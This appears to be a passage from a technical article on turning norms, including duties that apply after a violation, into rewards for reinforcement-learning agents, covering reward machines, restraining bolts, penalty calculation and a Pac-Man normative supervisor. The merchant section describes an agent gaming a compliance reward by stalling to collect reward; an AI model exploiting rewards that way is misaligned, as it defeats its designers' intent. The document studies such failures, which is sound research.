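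The duty to return the book persists in this way. But in Alechina and colleagues' system, a norm lapses as soon as someone obeys or violates it, so the library would need a separate rule for overdue books.

After day 3, the duty to "still return the book" has no deadline, which causes the same problem as the data company's duty to destroy its data "eventually". The reward below therefore treats the duty as punctual and subtracts 1 for every further day that ends with the book overdue. The duty to pay the fine doesn't persist, because the ban on borrowing replaces it after day 5.

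### Chains of violations

In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) use the operator ⊗ to write a duty and its replacements as a single norm. A ⊗ B ⊗ C means that A is obligatory, that B is obligatory if A is violated, and that C is obligatory if both are violated. The order matters, unlike in an ordinary "A or B or C".

Their main rule joins a duty to the duty that follows its violation. From "A is obligatory" and "if not A, then B is obligatory", it derives A ⊗ B. The library's rules produce two chains, because missing the first deadline creates two duties:

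- return by day 3 ⊗ pay by day 5 ⊗ don't borrow for a year
- return by day 3 ⊗ return late

A situation is ideal if the borrower fulfils the first duty in every chain. It is sub-ideal if she breaks the first duty in one or more chains but fulfils a later duty in each of those chains. It is non-ideal if she breaks every duty in at least one chain. A borrower who returns the book on day 4 and pays on day 5 is in a sub-ideal situation, and one who never returns the book is in a non-ideal situation.

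Joining the rules changes whether the borrower's situation counts as non-ideal. If "return by day 3" remained a separate norm, the borrower who returned the book late and paid the fine would have broken that norm with no way to make amends, so her situation would be non-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo therefore derive the chains first and discard any rule that a chain already contains before judging the situation.

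The three categories are coarse. Someone who pays the fine and someone who refuses to pay but then doesn't borrow for a year are both in sub-ideal situations if they return the book. Governatori and Rotolo leave degrees of violation to future work, but a reward already has degrees because it is a number.

The last duty in a chain also has to be one that people can break. Suppose the library's computer blocks the borrower's card after an unpaid fine, so she can't borrow for a year. Alechina and colleagues call this regimentation, as opposed to fines, which leave the forbidden behaviour possible but make it costly. With the card blocked, "she doesn't borrow for a year" is always true after an unpaid fine, so nobody can break the whole first chain. In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, a chain that ends in something always true is itself always true, so it no longer requires anything.

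*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) later showed how to translate a substantial fragment of these logics into classical modal logic, which has the usual obligation operator but no ⊗.

### A reward machine for the book

A reward machine is a finite automaton whose state changes with events in the environment and determines the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set $P$ of events that the agent can detect. In the simple version, a reward machine consists of:

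- a finite set $U$ of machine states, one of which is the starting state $u_0$
- a set $F$ of terminal states
- a transition function $\delta_u: U \times 2^P \to U \cup F$, which takes the current machine state and the set of events that have just occurred, and gives the next machine state
- a reward function $\delta_r: U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes the same inputs and gives a number.

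A labelling function $L$ connects the machine to the environment. $L(s,a,s')$ is the set of events that occur when action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the general version, each machine state supplies a Markovian reward function instead of single numbers, so an ordinary Markovian reward is a reward machine with one state.

In this example, the borrower runs at most one errand a day, which keeps the library's reward machine small. She loses 4 units of reward if she misses the first deadline and 1 for every later day that ends with the book overdue. She loses 2 when she pays the fine. If she doesn't pay in time, she loses 6, which represents the loans she will miss during the year.

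| Machine state | Situation | She returns the book | She pays | She does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | day 1, book out | end, 0 | D2, 0 | D2, 0 |
| D2 | day 2, book out | end, 0 | D3, 0 | D3, 0 |
| D3 | day 3, book out | end, 0 | L4, −4 | L4, −4 |
| L4 | day 4, book out, fine owed | F5, 0 | B, −3 | L5, −1 |
| L5 | day 5, book out, fine owed | end, −6 | B, −3 | B, −7 |
| F5 | day 5, book back, fine owed | (impossible) | end, −2 | end, −6 |
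| B | book overdue, fine paid or lapsed | end, 0 | B, −1 | B, −1 |

Each cell gives the next machine state and the reward. In the first three rows there is nothing to pay, so trying to pay has the same effect as doing nothing.

State B covers both a borrower who has paid and one who has lost the right to borrow, because both face the same rewards from then on. If the library also penalised borrowing during the ban, the machine would need another state.

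Three histories show how the machine works, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| History | Machine states | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits two days, returns on day 3 | D1, D2, D3, end | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| waits three days, returns on day 4, pays on day 5 | D1, D2, D3, L4, F5, end | 0, 0, −4, 0, −2 | −4.55 |
| waits five days, returns on day 6, never pays | D1, D2, D3, L4, L5, B, end | 0, 0, −4, −1, −7, 0 | −8.56 |

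The machine's penalty of 4 for missing the deadline is separate from the fine. Without the penalty, a borrower on day 3 who plans to return the book on day 4 and pay the fine on day 5 would lose only $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$ in discounted reward. If another evening with the book were worth 3 to her, she would do better to keep it. With the penalty, she would lose 5.62 and do better to return the book that day.

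### The extended MDP

These rewards depend on the history, but only through the machine state. If we pair each environment state $s$ with the current machine state $u$, we get an extended MDP in which the reward is Markovian. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'(s',u' \mid s,u,a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and its reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. (Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all later rewards are 0.)

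An optimal policy for the extended MDP is also optimal for the original reward on histories. The reward machine is deterministic, so each history in the environment produces exactly one sequence of machine states and corresponds to one history in the extended MDP, with the same probability and rewards. Any way of choosing actions therefore has the same expected return in both.

In a finite MDP with discounting, some policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as any policy that depends on the whole history. The current state of the extended MDP is the pair $(s,u)$, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history. Neufeld and colleagues credit the construction to Brafman and colleagues (2018) and the equivalence to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996).

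We can find the borrower's optimal policy by working backwards:

- In B, returning the book is worth 0, and waiting costs 1 a day.
- In F5, paying is worth −2, and not paying is worth −6.
- In L5, paying first and returning the book on the next day is worth −3. Returning it first is worth −6, because the deadline for the fine then passes.
- In L4, returning the book is worth $0.9 \times (-2) = -1.8$, paying is worth −3, and doing neither is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -3.7$.
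- In D3, returning the book is worth 0, and keeping it is worth $-4 + 0.9 \times (-1.8) = -5.62$.

So the optimal borrower returns the book on time. If she still has it on day 4, she returns it that day and pays the fine the next day. The reward therefore expresses the rules, including those that apply after a violation, in the sense that concerns optimal policies.

The agent has to see the machine state, just as the data company's agent had to see the remembered bit. Without it, the agent couldn't tell day 3, when it should return the book, from day 5, when it should pay the fine, because the book is still out on both days.

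### The cost of clocks and additional norms

Much of the machine just keeps track of time. If the borrower has $d$ days to return the book and then $f$ days to pay, the machine needs $d$ states for the days before the first deadline, $f$ states in which she still has the book and owes the fine, $f-1$ states in which she has returned the book but still owes the fine, and one state like B. The total is $d + 2f$, which is 7 for the example and 56 for a 28-day loan with 14 days to pay. Counting hours instead of days raises the 56 to 1,344.

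Each separate norm multiplies the number of states, whereas a clock only adds to it. Neufeld and colleagues build one automaton from each norm's violation specification, and each state of their extended MDP combines the environment state with the current state of every automaton. If a borrower has ten books, each with its own copy of the library's machine, there are $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of machine states, counting "end" as an eighth state.

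Many of these combinations may never occur. If she borrowed all ten books on the same day, their clocks always match, so one shared clock is enough. Ten separate machines for three-day deadlines, each with three days and an "end", have $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million. With one shared clock and one bit per book, there are only $3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$.

The automata also have to detect repeated violations. In Neufeld and colleagues' construction, after someone violates a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its starting state, ready for the next trigger. After someone violates a maintenance obligation, it stays in the same state because the duty is still in force. Someone who borrows twice during the ban therefore gets two penalties.

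### Reusing experience across machine states

An agent can learn in the extended MDP with ordinary Q-learning, which then keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ for each action in each pair of states. After each step, it moves the estimate for that pair and action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a').$$

This is slow, because the agent learns about only one machine state from each step. But the designer wrote the machine, so the agent can use it to work out what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After each real transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm calculates the reward and next machine state that would have followed from each machine state $\bar u$, and updates every $q(s,\bar u,a)$.

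Suppose the borrower does nothing on day 1. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for doing nothing in D1. The counterfactual method uses the same day to learn that doing nothing incurs a penalty of 4 in D3, 1 in L4, 7 in L5 and 1 in B, so the agent learns something about the consequences of lateness before it has ever been late.

This helps with Smith's difficulty in the gentle murder, where an agent that rarely breaks its primary duty gets little practice at what to do afterwards. It helps only partly, because the method invents new machine states but not new environment states. An agent can learn about paying in L5 by trying to pay on day 1, since the book is at home in both cases. It is harder to learn what to do in F5, because the book is then back at the library. A punctual borrower's loan ends as soon as she returns the book, so she never acts from that environment state. Smith's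 attack also changes the environment, so he gets no experience of what comes next if he refrains from it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the counterfactual method, combined with Q-learning on a table of estimates, converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on the environment's transition probabilities not depending on the machine state, which makes an invented experience as representative as a real one. If the librarians turned away people with overdue books, the probabilities would depend on the machine state, and a successful return on day 1 would wrongly suggest that a return on day 4 would succeed too. The designer would then have to include lateness in the environment state.

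Another method in the same paper divides the task into subtasks, one for each move between the reward machine's states. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse policy, because the agent learns to finish each subtask as quickly as possible, regardless of what follows. In the paper's example, an agent that has to bring coffee to an office learns to use the nearest coffee machine, even though another would make the whole trip shorter.

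### Debts without a limit

A reward machine has only finitely many states, so it cannot track some duties. Suppose an agent can withdraw money from a client's account. It must not do so without authorisation, and it must repay every unauthorised withdrawal before the account closes. All withdrawals are the same size, there is no limit on their number, and the environment state doesn't record the debt. The reward at closing should be 0 if the agent has repaid everything and −5 otherwise.

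No reward machine can do this. Suppose a machine has $m$ states, and consider the $m+1$ histories in which the agent has made $0, 1, \dots, m$ unauthorised withdrawals. There are more histories than states, so two of them, with $i < j$ withdrawals, leave the machine in the same state. If the agent then makes $i$ repayments and closes the account, the machine gives the same reward at closing in both cases, even though the agent has repaid everything in the first case and still owes $j - i$ repayments in the second.

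If each unauthorised withdrawal earns −1 and each repayment +1, the reward is Markovian and its undiscounted total equals minus the outstanding debt. But an agent that has cleared its debts could then earn more by "repaying" money it never took. To prevent this, the reward for repayment has to stop once the debt is zero, which again requires keeping count of the debt.

The difficulty disappears if there is a limit. If the bank allows at most 20 withdrawals, the machine needs 21 states to record the debt. It also disappears if the environment state includes the debt, but without a limit the environment then has infinitely many states.

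*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can depend on whether a counter is zero and can raise or lower it by a fixed whole number. One counter is enough for the client's account. A withdrawal adds 1, a repayment subtracts 1 unless the counter is already at zero, and closing the account earns 0 if the counter is at zero and −5 otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, which has the same structure, an agent has to visit a cell marked A some number of times, then a cell marked B, and then a cell marked C exactly as often as A.

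The agent now has to see the counter, so the extended MDP has a separate state for each counter value. Bester and colleagues keep the number of states finite by limiting the length of an episode, so no counter can exceed that length multiplied by the largest amount a transition can add. With such a limit, a large enough reward machine could replace the counting machine, but it would need more states for longer episodes, while the counting machine's description would stay the same.

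A single counter records how many debts there are but not who is owed. Suppose the agent has taken money from four clients and must repay the most recent one first. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a stack, a list in which items can be added or removed only at the top. Each withdrawal puts the client's name on the stack, and a correct repayment removes the top name. A machine with one stack is more expressive than a machine with one counter, but a machine with two counters is more expressive than either, since it can simulate any computer program.

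A stack of up to 20 names, drawn from four clients, has about 1.5 trillion possible states. But to decide whom to repay next, the agent needs only the top name, so it has to distinguish five cases, including the empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues define policies that use only the top $k$ items and give a condition under which these policies do as well as those that use the whole stack.

In one test, an agent had to find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its path exactly to the start. The stack recorded each move. An agent that saw only the top item learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. An agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did an agent that used a counter machine and ordinary Q-learning. A counting agent that also used counterfactual experiences never learned it, probably because it had too many counter values to update.

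However, on a letter-counting task similar to Bester and colleagues' example, the two best agents were the counting agent with counterfactual experiences and the agent that saw only the top of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the machine to suit the task.

### Machines, formulas and averages

Researchers disagree about whether LTL is more expressive than reward machines. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL, because they recognise the same patterns as regular expressions and so can't express conditions on an infinite sequence. Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, found that reward machines and LTL can each express something the other can't.

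The disagreement comes largely from different meanings of "express". The 2026 work asks which histories a formalism can pick out, whereas Subramani and colleagues ask which rankings of policies it can produce. (Even for picking out finite histories, LTLf is not the stronger language. A two-state machine can tell whether someone has returned an odd or even number of books late, and no LTLf formula can.)

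In Subramani and colleagues' comparison, an LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy it. Suppose three borrowers each follow a fixed plan, with no randomness. One returns the book on time, another is late but pays the fine, and the third is late and never pays. Any LTL formula is either true or false of each plan, so at least two borrowers get the same score, whereas the library's reward machine gives them three different totals.

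LTL has the advantage for a duty to return the book eventually, however late. Consider borrowers who return an overdue book with probability $\varepsilon$ each day. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, however small, the book is certain to come back, so the formula has probability 1. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the probability drops to 0. Subramani and colleagues prove that a reward machine with discounting can't produce such a jump, because a tiny change in a policy changes its value only slightly. If the return of the book earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is

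$$\frac{\varepsilon}{0.1 + 0.9\varepsilon},$$

which shrinks smoothly to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does.

A long-run average reward can also produce the jump, which is why it suited the data company's duty. But the average is not affected by anything that happens only at the beginning. A borrower who is late once in her first week and on time from then on gets the same average as one who is always on time, even though she broke a rule and owes a fine.

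The policies in this comparison choose actions based only on the environment state, not the machine state. The results therefore concern how well each formalism can rank such policies. They leave out the main practical benefit of a reward machine, which is that the agent can use the machine's memory to choose its actions.

A designer can also write a specification in another language and translate it into a reward machine, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. The library could write one LTLf formula for a missed return, another for each overdue day and a third for an unpaid fine, and attach a penalty to each, as Neufeld and colleagues do in their "restraining bolts". Each formula is still only true or false, but the sum of the penalties can rank all three borrowers correctly.

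## The travelling merchant: separate penalties for the first duty and the second

The library's reward machine gives a borrower separate penalties for keeping a book too long and for not paying the fine. Researchers at TU Wien tested the same approach on agents that learn by trial and error, using a small computer game in which the agent plays a travelling merchant.

The merchant starts at home on one side of a map and heads for a market on the other. On the way he can take wood from trees and ore from rocks. He earns points when he collects a resource and more when he delivers it. In dangerous areas, bandits attack him. He can fight them off, hand over everything he is carrying, or try to run away, which always fails in these experiments. A merchant who learns only from the points takes the route with the most resources and fights in the dangerous areas.

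The researchers then added two "pacifist" norms:

- O(¬*danger*|⊤): he ought to stay out of dangerous areas.
- O(*hand over*|*danger* ∧ *attacked*): if bandits attack him in one, he ought to hand over his goods.

Every route to the market passes through a dangerous area near the merchant's home. Further on, he can choose between a route through a second dangerous area and a safe route with fewer resources. A good pacifist would hand over his goods in the first area, which he can't avoid, and then take the safe route.

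### One formula loses one duty

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues looked for a single LTL formula that would produce this behaviour. They considered general versions of the two standards from the Privacy Act. Full compliance allows no violations, while weak compliance allows a violation if the agent then obeys a contrary-to-duty obligation for exactly that case. They proved that each standard makes one of the merchant's duties redundant.

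Their Proposition 1 is about full compliance. Deleting the duty to hand over goods doesn't change which histories are fully compliant. A history that complies with all the norms still complies after we delete one. Conversely, if a history complies with all the remaining norms, the merchant never enters a dangerous area, so the deleted duty never applies and he can't have violated it.

Proposition 2 is about weak compliance, for which we can delete the duty to avoid danger. Deleting it can't turn a weakly compliant history into a non-compliant one. Conversely, suppose a history is weakly compliant with the remaining norms. The merchant must have handed over his goods whenever he had to, because no further duty could make up for a failure to do so. So if he entered a dangerous area, he did what he ought to do there, which is enough for weak compliance.

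Proposition 2 has two conditions. The duty to hand over goods must not have a contrary-to-duty obligation of its own, and no other norm may depend on the deleted duty. The fictional Privacy Act fails the second condition because its ban on collecting medical data depends on the ban on collecting personal data.

On the merchant's map, both formulas lead to the wrong behaviour. The formula for full compliance reduces to G ¬*danger*, so the merchant can never leave home. The formula for weak compliance lets him enter any dangerous area as long as he hands over his goods there, so his best route goes through both areas. Neufeld and colleagues worked out these routes by hand because the software they wanted to use to enforce the formulas was still under development. Their normative supervisor, a program that filters the agent's actions, produced the right behaviour on the same map.

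The weak formula is also flawed because its labels describe states, not actions. It represents "hand over your goods" as carrying something now and nothing at the next step, so a merchant who enters a dangerous area with empty hands violates the formula whatever he does.

The pacifist norms also need at least three grades. Staying out of danger is best, handing over goods in a dangerous area is worse, and fighting there is worst. A single formula can't separate all three grades, just as it can't separate all three library borrowers.

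### Restraining bolts

Numbers can express more than two grades, and a restraining bolt attaches a separate number to each formula in a list. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, took the name from a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. The formulas are in LTLf or a more expressive logic, and each number is a reward. At every step, the bolt adds a formula's reward to the agent's usual reward if the history so far satisfies that formula. It also gives the agent the current state of each formula's automaton, so that the agent can learn in the extended MDP.

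The agent and the bolt can have different sensors. In one experiment, an agent played the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The agent observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt observed the bricks and rewarded the agent for clearing the columns from left to right. The agent learned to do this without seeing the bricks, because the automaton's state showed how far it had got. De Giacomo and colleagues also prove more generally that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton states, provided that the observations available only to the bolt would not help the agent predict what happens next.

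A designer could use a bolt to reward the merchant separately for avoiding danger and for handing over his goods. In their AIhub article, Ciabattoni and Neufeld say this is why bolts can handle contrary-to-duty obligations when a single formula can't.

### Why rewarding compliance makes the merchant stall

But a bolt that rewards compliance has trouble with conditional norms. Suppose the merchant may not take wood, so that the compliance specification is G(*tree* → ¬*extract*). This formula is true as long as he stays away from trees, so the bolt rewards him at every step where he does nothing wrong, even when the norm doesn't apply. De Giacomo and colleagues did not run into this problem because their formulas described goals, and each episode ended once the agent reached the goal.

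In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues showed the effect on a small map with one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant gets 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for each one he delivers. The bolt adds a reward of $r$ for every compliant step. Starting in the dangerous area, the merchant could follow any of these policies:

| Policy | Points from the game | Rewards from the bolt |
|---|---|---|
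| obey: take only the ore and sell it | $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10}$ | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9)$ |
| take the wood too and sell both | $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10}$ | the same, minus $r\gamma^4$ |
| stall | $-50\gamma^{15}$ | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{14})$ |

The merchant stalls by repeatedly trying to run away from the bandits. Every attempt fails, but the bolt keeps rewarding him because he isn't taking wood. After 15 attempts he has suffered the maximum damage and loses 50 points.

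Obeying is better than taking the wood if the lost reward $r\gamma^4$ outweighs the extra points, $50\gamma^4 + 100\gamma^{10}$. Dividing by $\gamma^4$ gives

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6.$$

Obeying is better than stalling if the points outweigh the bolt's rewards for the five extra steps:

$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the merchant takes the wood unless the reward $r$ is above 103.14, and he stalls unless $r$ is below 59.99. No value of $r$ prevents both problems, and both occur when $r$ is between 59.99 and 103.14.

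A different discount factor could help. With $\gamma = 0.8$, any reward between about 77 and 123 satisfies both inequalities. Neufeld and colleagues reply that the designer may already have tuned $\gamma$ to help the agent learn its main task.

One step in the calculation is also questionable, because it takes away the bolt's reward only at the moment the merchant takes the wood. Once an "always" formula becomes false, it stays false, so under De Giacomo and colleagues' definition he would lose the reward for the rest of the trip. Any $r$ above 22.01 would then protect the tree, which seems to leave a wide range of workable values below 59.99.

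The conclusion still holds, however, if the merchant can keep track of his damage. He can then try to run away up to 14 times, fight his way out before he reaches the maximum, and finish the trip as usual. When $r$ is above 21.62, this plan is better than going straight to the market, so no suitable reward exists.

### Penalising violations instead

In the original calculation, a reward of $r$ for every compliant step has the same effect as a penalty of $r$ for each violation plus a bonus of $r$ for every step, compliant or not. The bonus would make no difference if all trips took equally long, but the merchant can lengthen his trip, and the bonus rewards him for doing so.

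Neufeld and colleagues therefore inverted the bolt. Their normative restraining bolt attaches a negative reward to each norm's violation specification and gives no reward for compliance. In the tree example, obeying is now worth 75.37, stalling is worth −10.29, and taking the wood is worth $143.04 - 0.656p$, where $p$ is the penalty. Any penalty above 103.14 makes obeying the best policy. This lower limit on the penalty is the same as before, but there is no longer an upper limit.

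The inspiration came from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity and an unspecified sanction. Under this definition, as Smiley (2014) summarises it in *Relative necessity*, an act is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does.

With only one sanction, this definition is not much help to the merchant after a violation. Once he is in a dangerous area, he has incurred the same sanction whether he then fights or hands over his goods. The normative bolt avoids this problem by giving each norm its own penalty and adding the penalties together.

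For the pacifist norms, Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties at 5 and 120:

| Situation at one step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| outside the dangerous areas | 0 |
| in a dangerous area, handing over goods to attackers | 5 |
| in a dangerous area, fighting attackers or trying to run away | 125 |

After 5,000 episodes of training, the merchant handed over his goods in the area near home and then took the safe route, although the other route had more resources.

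The merchant takes the safe route only if the automaton resets after each violation, as it does for repeated offences in the library. Without the reset, entering another dangerous area after the first would add no penalty, so he would have no reason to avoid it.

Permissions work in the opposite way. In another experiment, taking wood carried a penalty of 100, but the merchant was allowed to take some if he had none. The bolt added a reward of 100 for this exception, which cancelled the penalty, and he took wood exactly once. The bolt can thus distinguish an exception, which cancels the penalty for breaking the general rule, from a contrary-to-duty obligation, where a merchant who hands over his goods still incurs the penalty of 5 for being in danger. Claßen and Delgrande's ranking procedure could not make this distinction for eating pizza by hand.

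### The merchant had to leave home

In the pacifist experiment, the researchers forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so he had to enter the dangerous area near home. He could have complied with both norms by staying at home, had he been free to do so. In a later experiment, where he could move freely and his only norm was to avoid danger, he did stay near home, circling until the episode ended.

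This makes the comparison with the 2022 formulas less direct than it looks. The formula for full compliance kept the merchant at home, but a high enough separate penalty for entering dangerous areas can do the same. The formula would still fail if he had to move because, like the joint formula for the two driving norms, it would be false after the first violation whatever he did next. He would then have no reason to hand over his goods or avoid the other dangerous area.

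### Calculating the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In 2025, they replaced this with a calculation, using methods from multi-objective reinforcement learning. The merchant's reward is now a list instead of one number. One entry contains his points from the game, and each norm has its own entry, which is −1 when he violates the norm and 0 otherwise. A policy therefore has a separate value for the game and for each norm.

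A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher value for any norm from any state. Such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, because its value for a norm is the negative of that number. A maximally compliant policy exists if, in every state, some action is best for all the norms at once.

If the norms conflict, there may be no such action. The designer then ranks the norms lexicographically, so that a lower norm only decides between policies that are equally good for every higher one. At least one policy is always best under this ordering.

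To train the merchant with ordinary Q-learning, the researchers still have to combine the list into a single number. They multiply each norm's entry by a weight, which acts as its penalty, and give the game's points a weight of 1. An algorithm finds suitable weights before training:

1. Compute the convex hull, which consists of every policy that is best for some choice of weights.
2. Choose the policy on the hull that the ranking of norms puts first.
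3. Use a linear program to find the weights with the smallest sum that make this policy better than every other policy on the hull by some small margin.

A made-up example with one norm, "avoid danger", shows how this works.

| Policy | Points | Violations | Total with weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe route | 60 | 0 | $60$ |
| one dangerous area, fast | 90 | 1 | $90 - w$ |
| one dangerous area, slow | 70 | 1 | $70 - w$ |
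| two dangerous areas | 100 | 2 | $100 - 2w$ |

Of the four policies, only the slow route through one dangerous area is not on the hull, because it is always 20 points worse than the fast route through one. Going through two dangerous areas is best if $w$ is below 10, the fast route through one is best between 10 and 30, and the safe route is best above 30. The linear program therefore returns a weight just above 30.

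For the pacifist norms, the algorithm found weights of 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods. The merchant again had to keep moving towards the market, and he behaved as he had with the penalties of 5 and 120. The ranking made no difference here because the two norms don't conflict.

The researchers also proved that any policy that is optimal for the calculated weights respects the ranking from every state. The linear program in the theorem compares policies from every state, but the merchant's program compared them only from the start, to save time. His value from the start does not depend on what he would do in the dangerous area he avoids, just as the two Smiths had the same value because neither ever attacked. If he reached that area with more goods than he had in the area near home, he would have more to gain by fighting, and a weight of 67.7 might be too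 low. The calculation did at least account for his behaviour in the area near home, because he was forced to pass through it.

### A deadline at sunset

Another 2025 experiment used norms that do conflict. The merchant's top priority was to reach the market before sunset, and his second was to avoid danger. He could move freely this time, but every route to the market passed through a dangerous area, so he had to violate one of the norms. He went through the dangerous area near home, avoided the other one, and reached the market in time. The weights were 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for danger.

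Calculating these two weights took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The other calculations, including those for the pacifist norms, ran on a computer with 16 GB. Computing the hull takes the most resources, because in the worst case the hull contains every policy. With four actions and only 20 states, that is about 1.1 trillion policies, and each norm's automaton can multiply the number of states. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues dropped this calculation when working with larger environments and searched for penalties by sampling instead.

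The designer can change the norms after training because the merchant learns a separate set of estimates for each norm. Setting a norm's weight to 0 suspends it. This may require running the linear program again, but not recomputing the hull. In one test, the merchant was permitted to take wood only after 15 steps. She left the first tree alone and took wood from the second.

An unforeseen situation can also make it right to break a norm. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) adds a version of the bolt for such cases, which treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

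### What needs memory and what doesn't

Neufeld and colleagues present bolts as a way to give rewards that depend on history, although by their definitions neither of the pacifist norms needs any memory. The merchant's state already records whether he is in a dangerous area and whether bandits are attacking him. The automaton for each norm waits for a violation and, after the reset, returns at once to its only other state, so it is in the same state at every step and stores no history. The penalty of 120 applies whenever the state includes *danger* and *attacked* and the action isn't handing over goods, which makes it an ordinary Markovian reward.

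In this respect the merchant is like the driver who should slow down when the car behind is too close, and unlike the company that has to know how it obtained its data. The experiments show that separate penalties can produce the right behaviour after a violation the agent can see. They don't test whether an agent can learn a duty that depends on a past violation.

The sunset deadline does need memory. Its automaton has to record that the merchant has left home and has not yet reached the market. If he is still on the road at sunset, he should get one penalty for missing the deadline, not one at every later step. The label for "the sun is down" is the same at all of those steps, so the automaton also has to record whether he has already received the penalty.

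### What the weights measure

The weights measure what the merchant could gain from a violation, not how serious the violation is. In the example with four routes, the weight had to be above 30 because entering one dangerous area earned 30 extra points. If it had earned only 3, a weight just above 3 would have been enough, although the norm would have been the same. The weights for failing to hand over goods to bandits (67.7) and walking into danger (2.9) therefore don't show that the first violation is more than 20 times as bad as the second.

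The weights from the experiments fit this explanation. "Avoid danger" has a weight of 2.9 in the pacifist experiment and 57.5 in the sunset experiment. This is probably because a pacifist who enters the dangerous area on the richer route has to hand over his goods and so has little to gain there, while in the sunset experiment the merchant may fight and keep everything. The duty that applies after the violation therefore seems to be the pacifist's main deterrent from committing it.

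The sunset experiment also gives the lower-ranked norm the higher weight, so only the ranking shows which norm matters more. The merchant already has a profit incentive to reach the market, so a small penalty for missing the deadline is enough to get him through the first dangerous area. He has no such incentive to take the safe route, so the penalty for danger has to be larger.

A large enough reward can therefore still outweigh the calculated penalties, as it can Smith's. They are high enough for this map but might be too low if the dangerous route had more trees.

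*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) does use weights to express importance. A robot can suspend a norm at any step for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The paper's vacuum-cleaning robot has a weight of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for not damaging itself and 40,000 for not letting a human come to harm. If the robot finds broken glass, cleaning it up damages the robot and incurs a penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, because there is a one-in-eight chance that a human will walk in, so the robot cleans it up. The weights are the same in every environment, but they are not guaranteed to be high enough to prevent a violation when the robot has another task to pursue.

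Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, object to using any number to express severity. If penalties are added together, enough minor violations will count as worse than a major one, even where no number of them should. In their example, drones and a helicopter guard a harbour. A drone should watch the restricted area, and if none does, the helicopter should. Someone should intercept any unauthorised boat, and if nobody does, someone should report it. Drones should also keep their location secret. The most serious violation is neither intercepting nor reporting an unauthorised boat, while revealing a drone's location is among the least serious.

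Gasparini and colleagues rank situations using these duties and the order of severity. Their planner first reduces the most serious violations as far as it can, then reduces the less serious ones without undoing that reduction. A drone will therefore reveal its location to intercept a boat if no one else can, however many times it has to.

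## Pac-Man: duties after a violation in larger environments

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and eats food pellets while avoiding ghosts. In the version the Vienna researchers use, each pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, every step loses 1, and running into a ghost ends the game. A few power pellets scare the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbid eating ghosts and call a Pac-Man who obeys "vegan". The ghosts move at random, so they can trap even a careful Pac-Man so that he cannot comply. The game also has too many states for the calculation that found the merchant's penalties.

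### Filtering actions with a theorem prover

The group's first method for Pac-Man left his reward alone. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe how their normative supervisor checks a trained agent's options at every step:

1. It translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule can give way to an exception or a stronger rule.
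2. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and Pac-Man takes the remaining one with the highest expected score.
4. If no action remains, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It scores each action by the number of rules that apply minus the number that the action defeats, and keeps the actions with the highest score.

In a maze of 20 by 11 cells, Pac-Man ate about 1.74 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. He won about 91 per cent of games either way. Almost all the remaining violations happened when he was in a narrow passage with a scared ghost on each side, where any action, even standing still, could lead to eating one.

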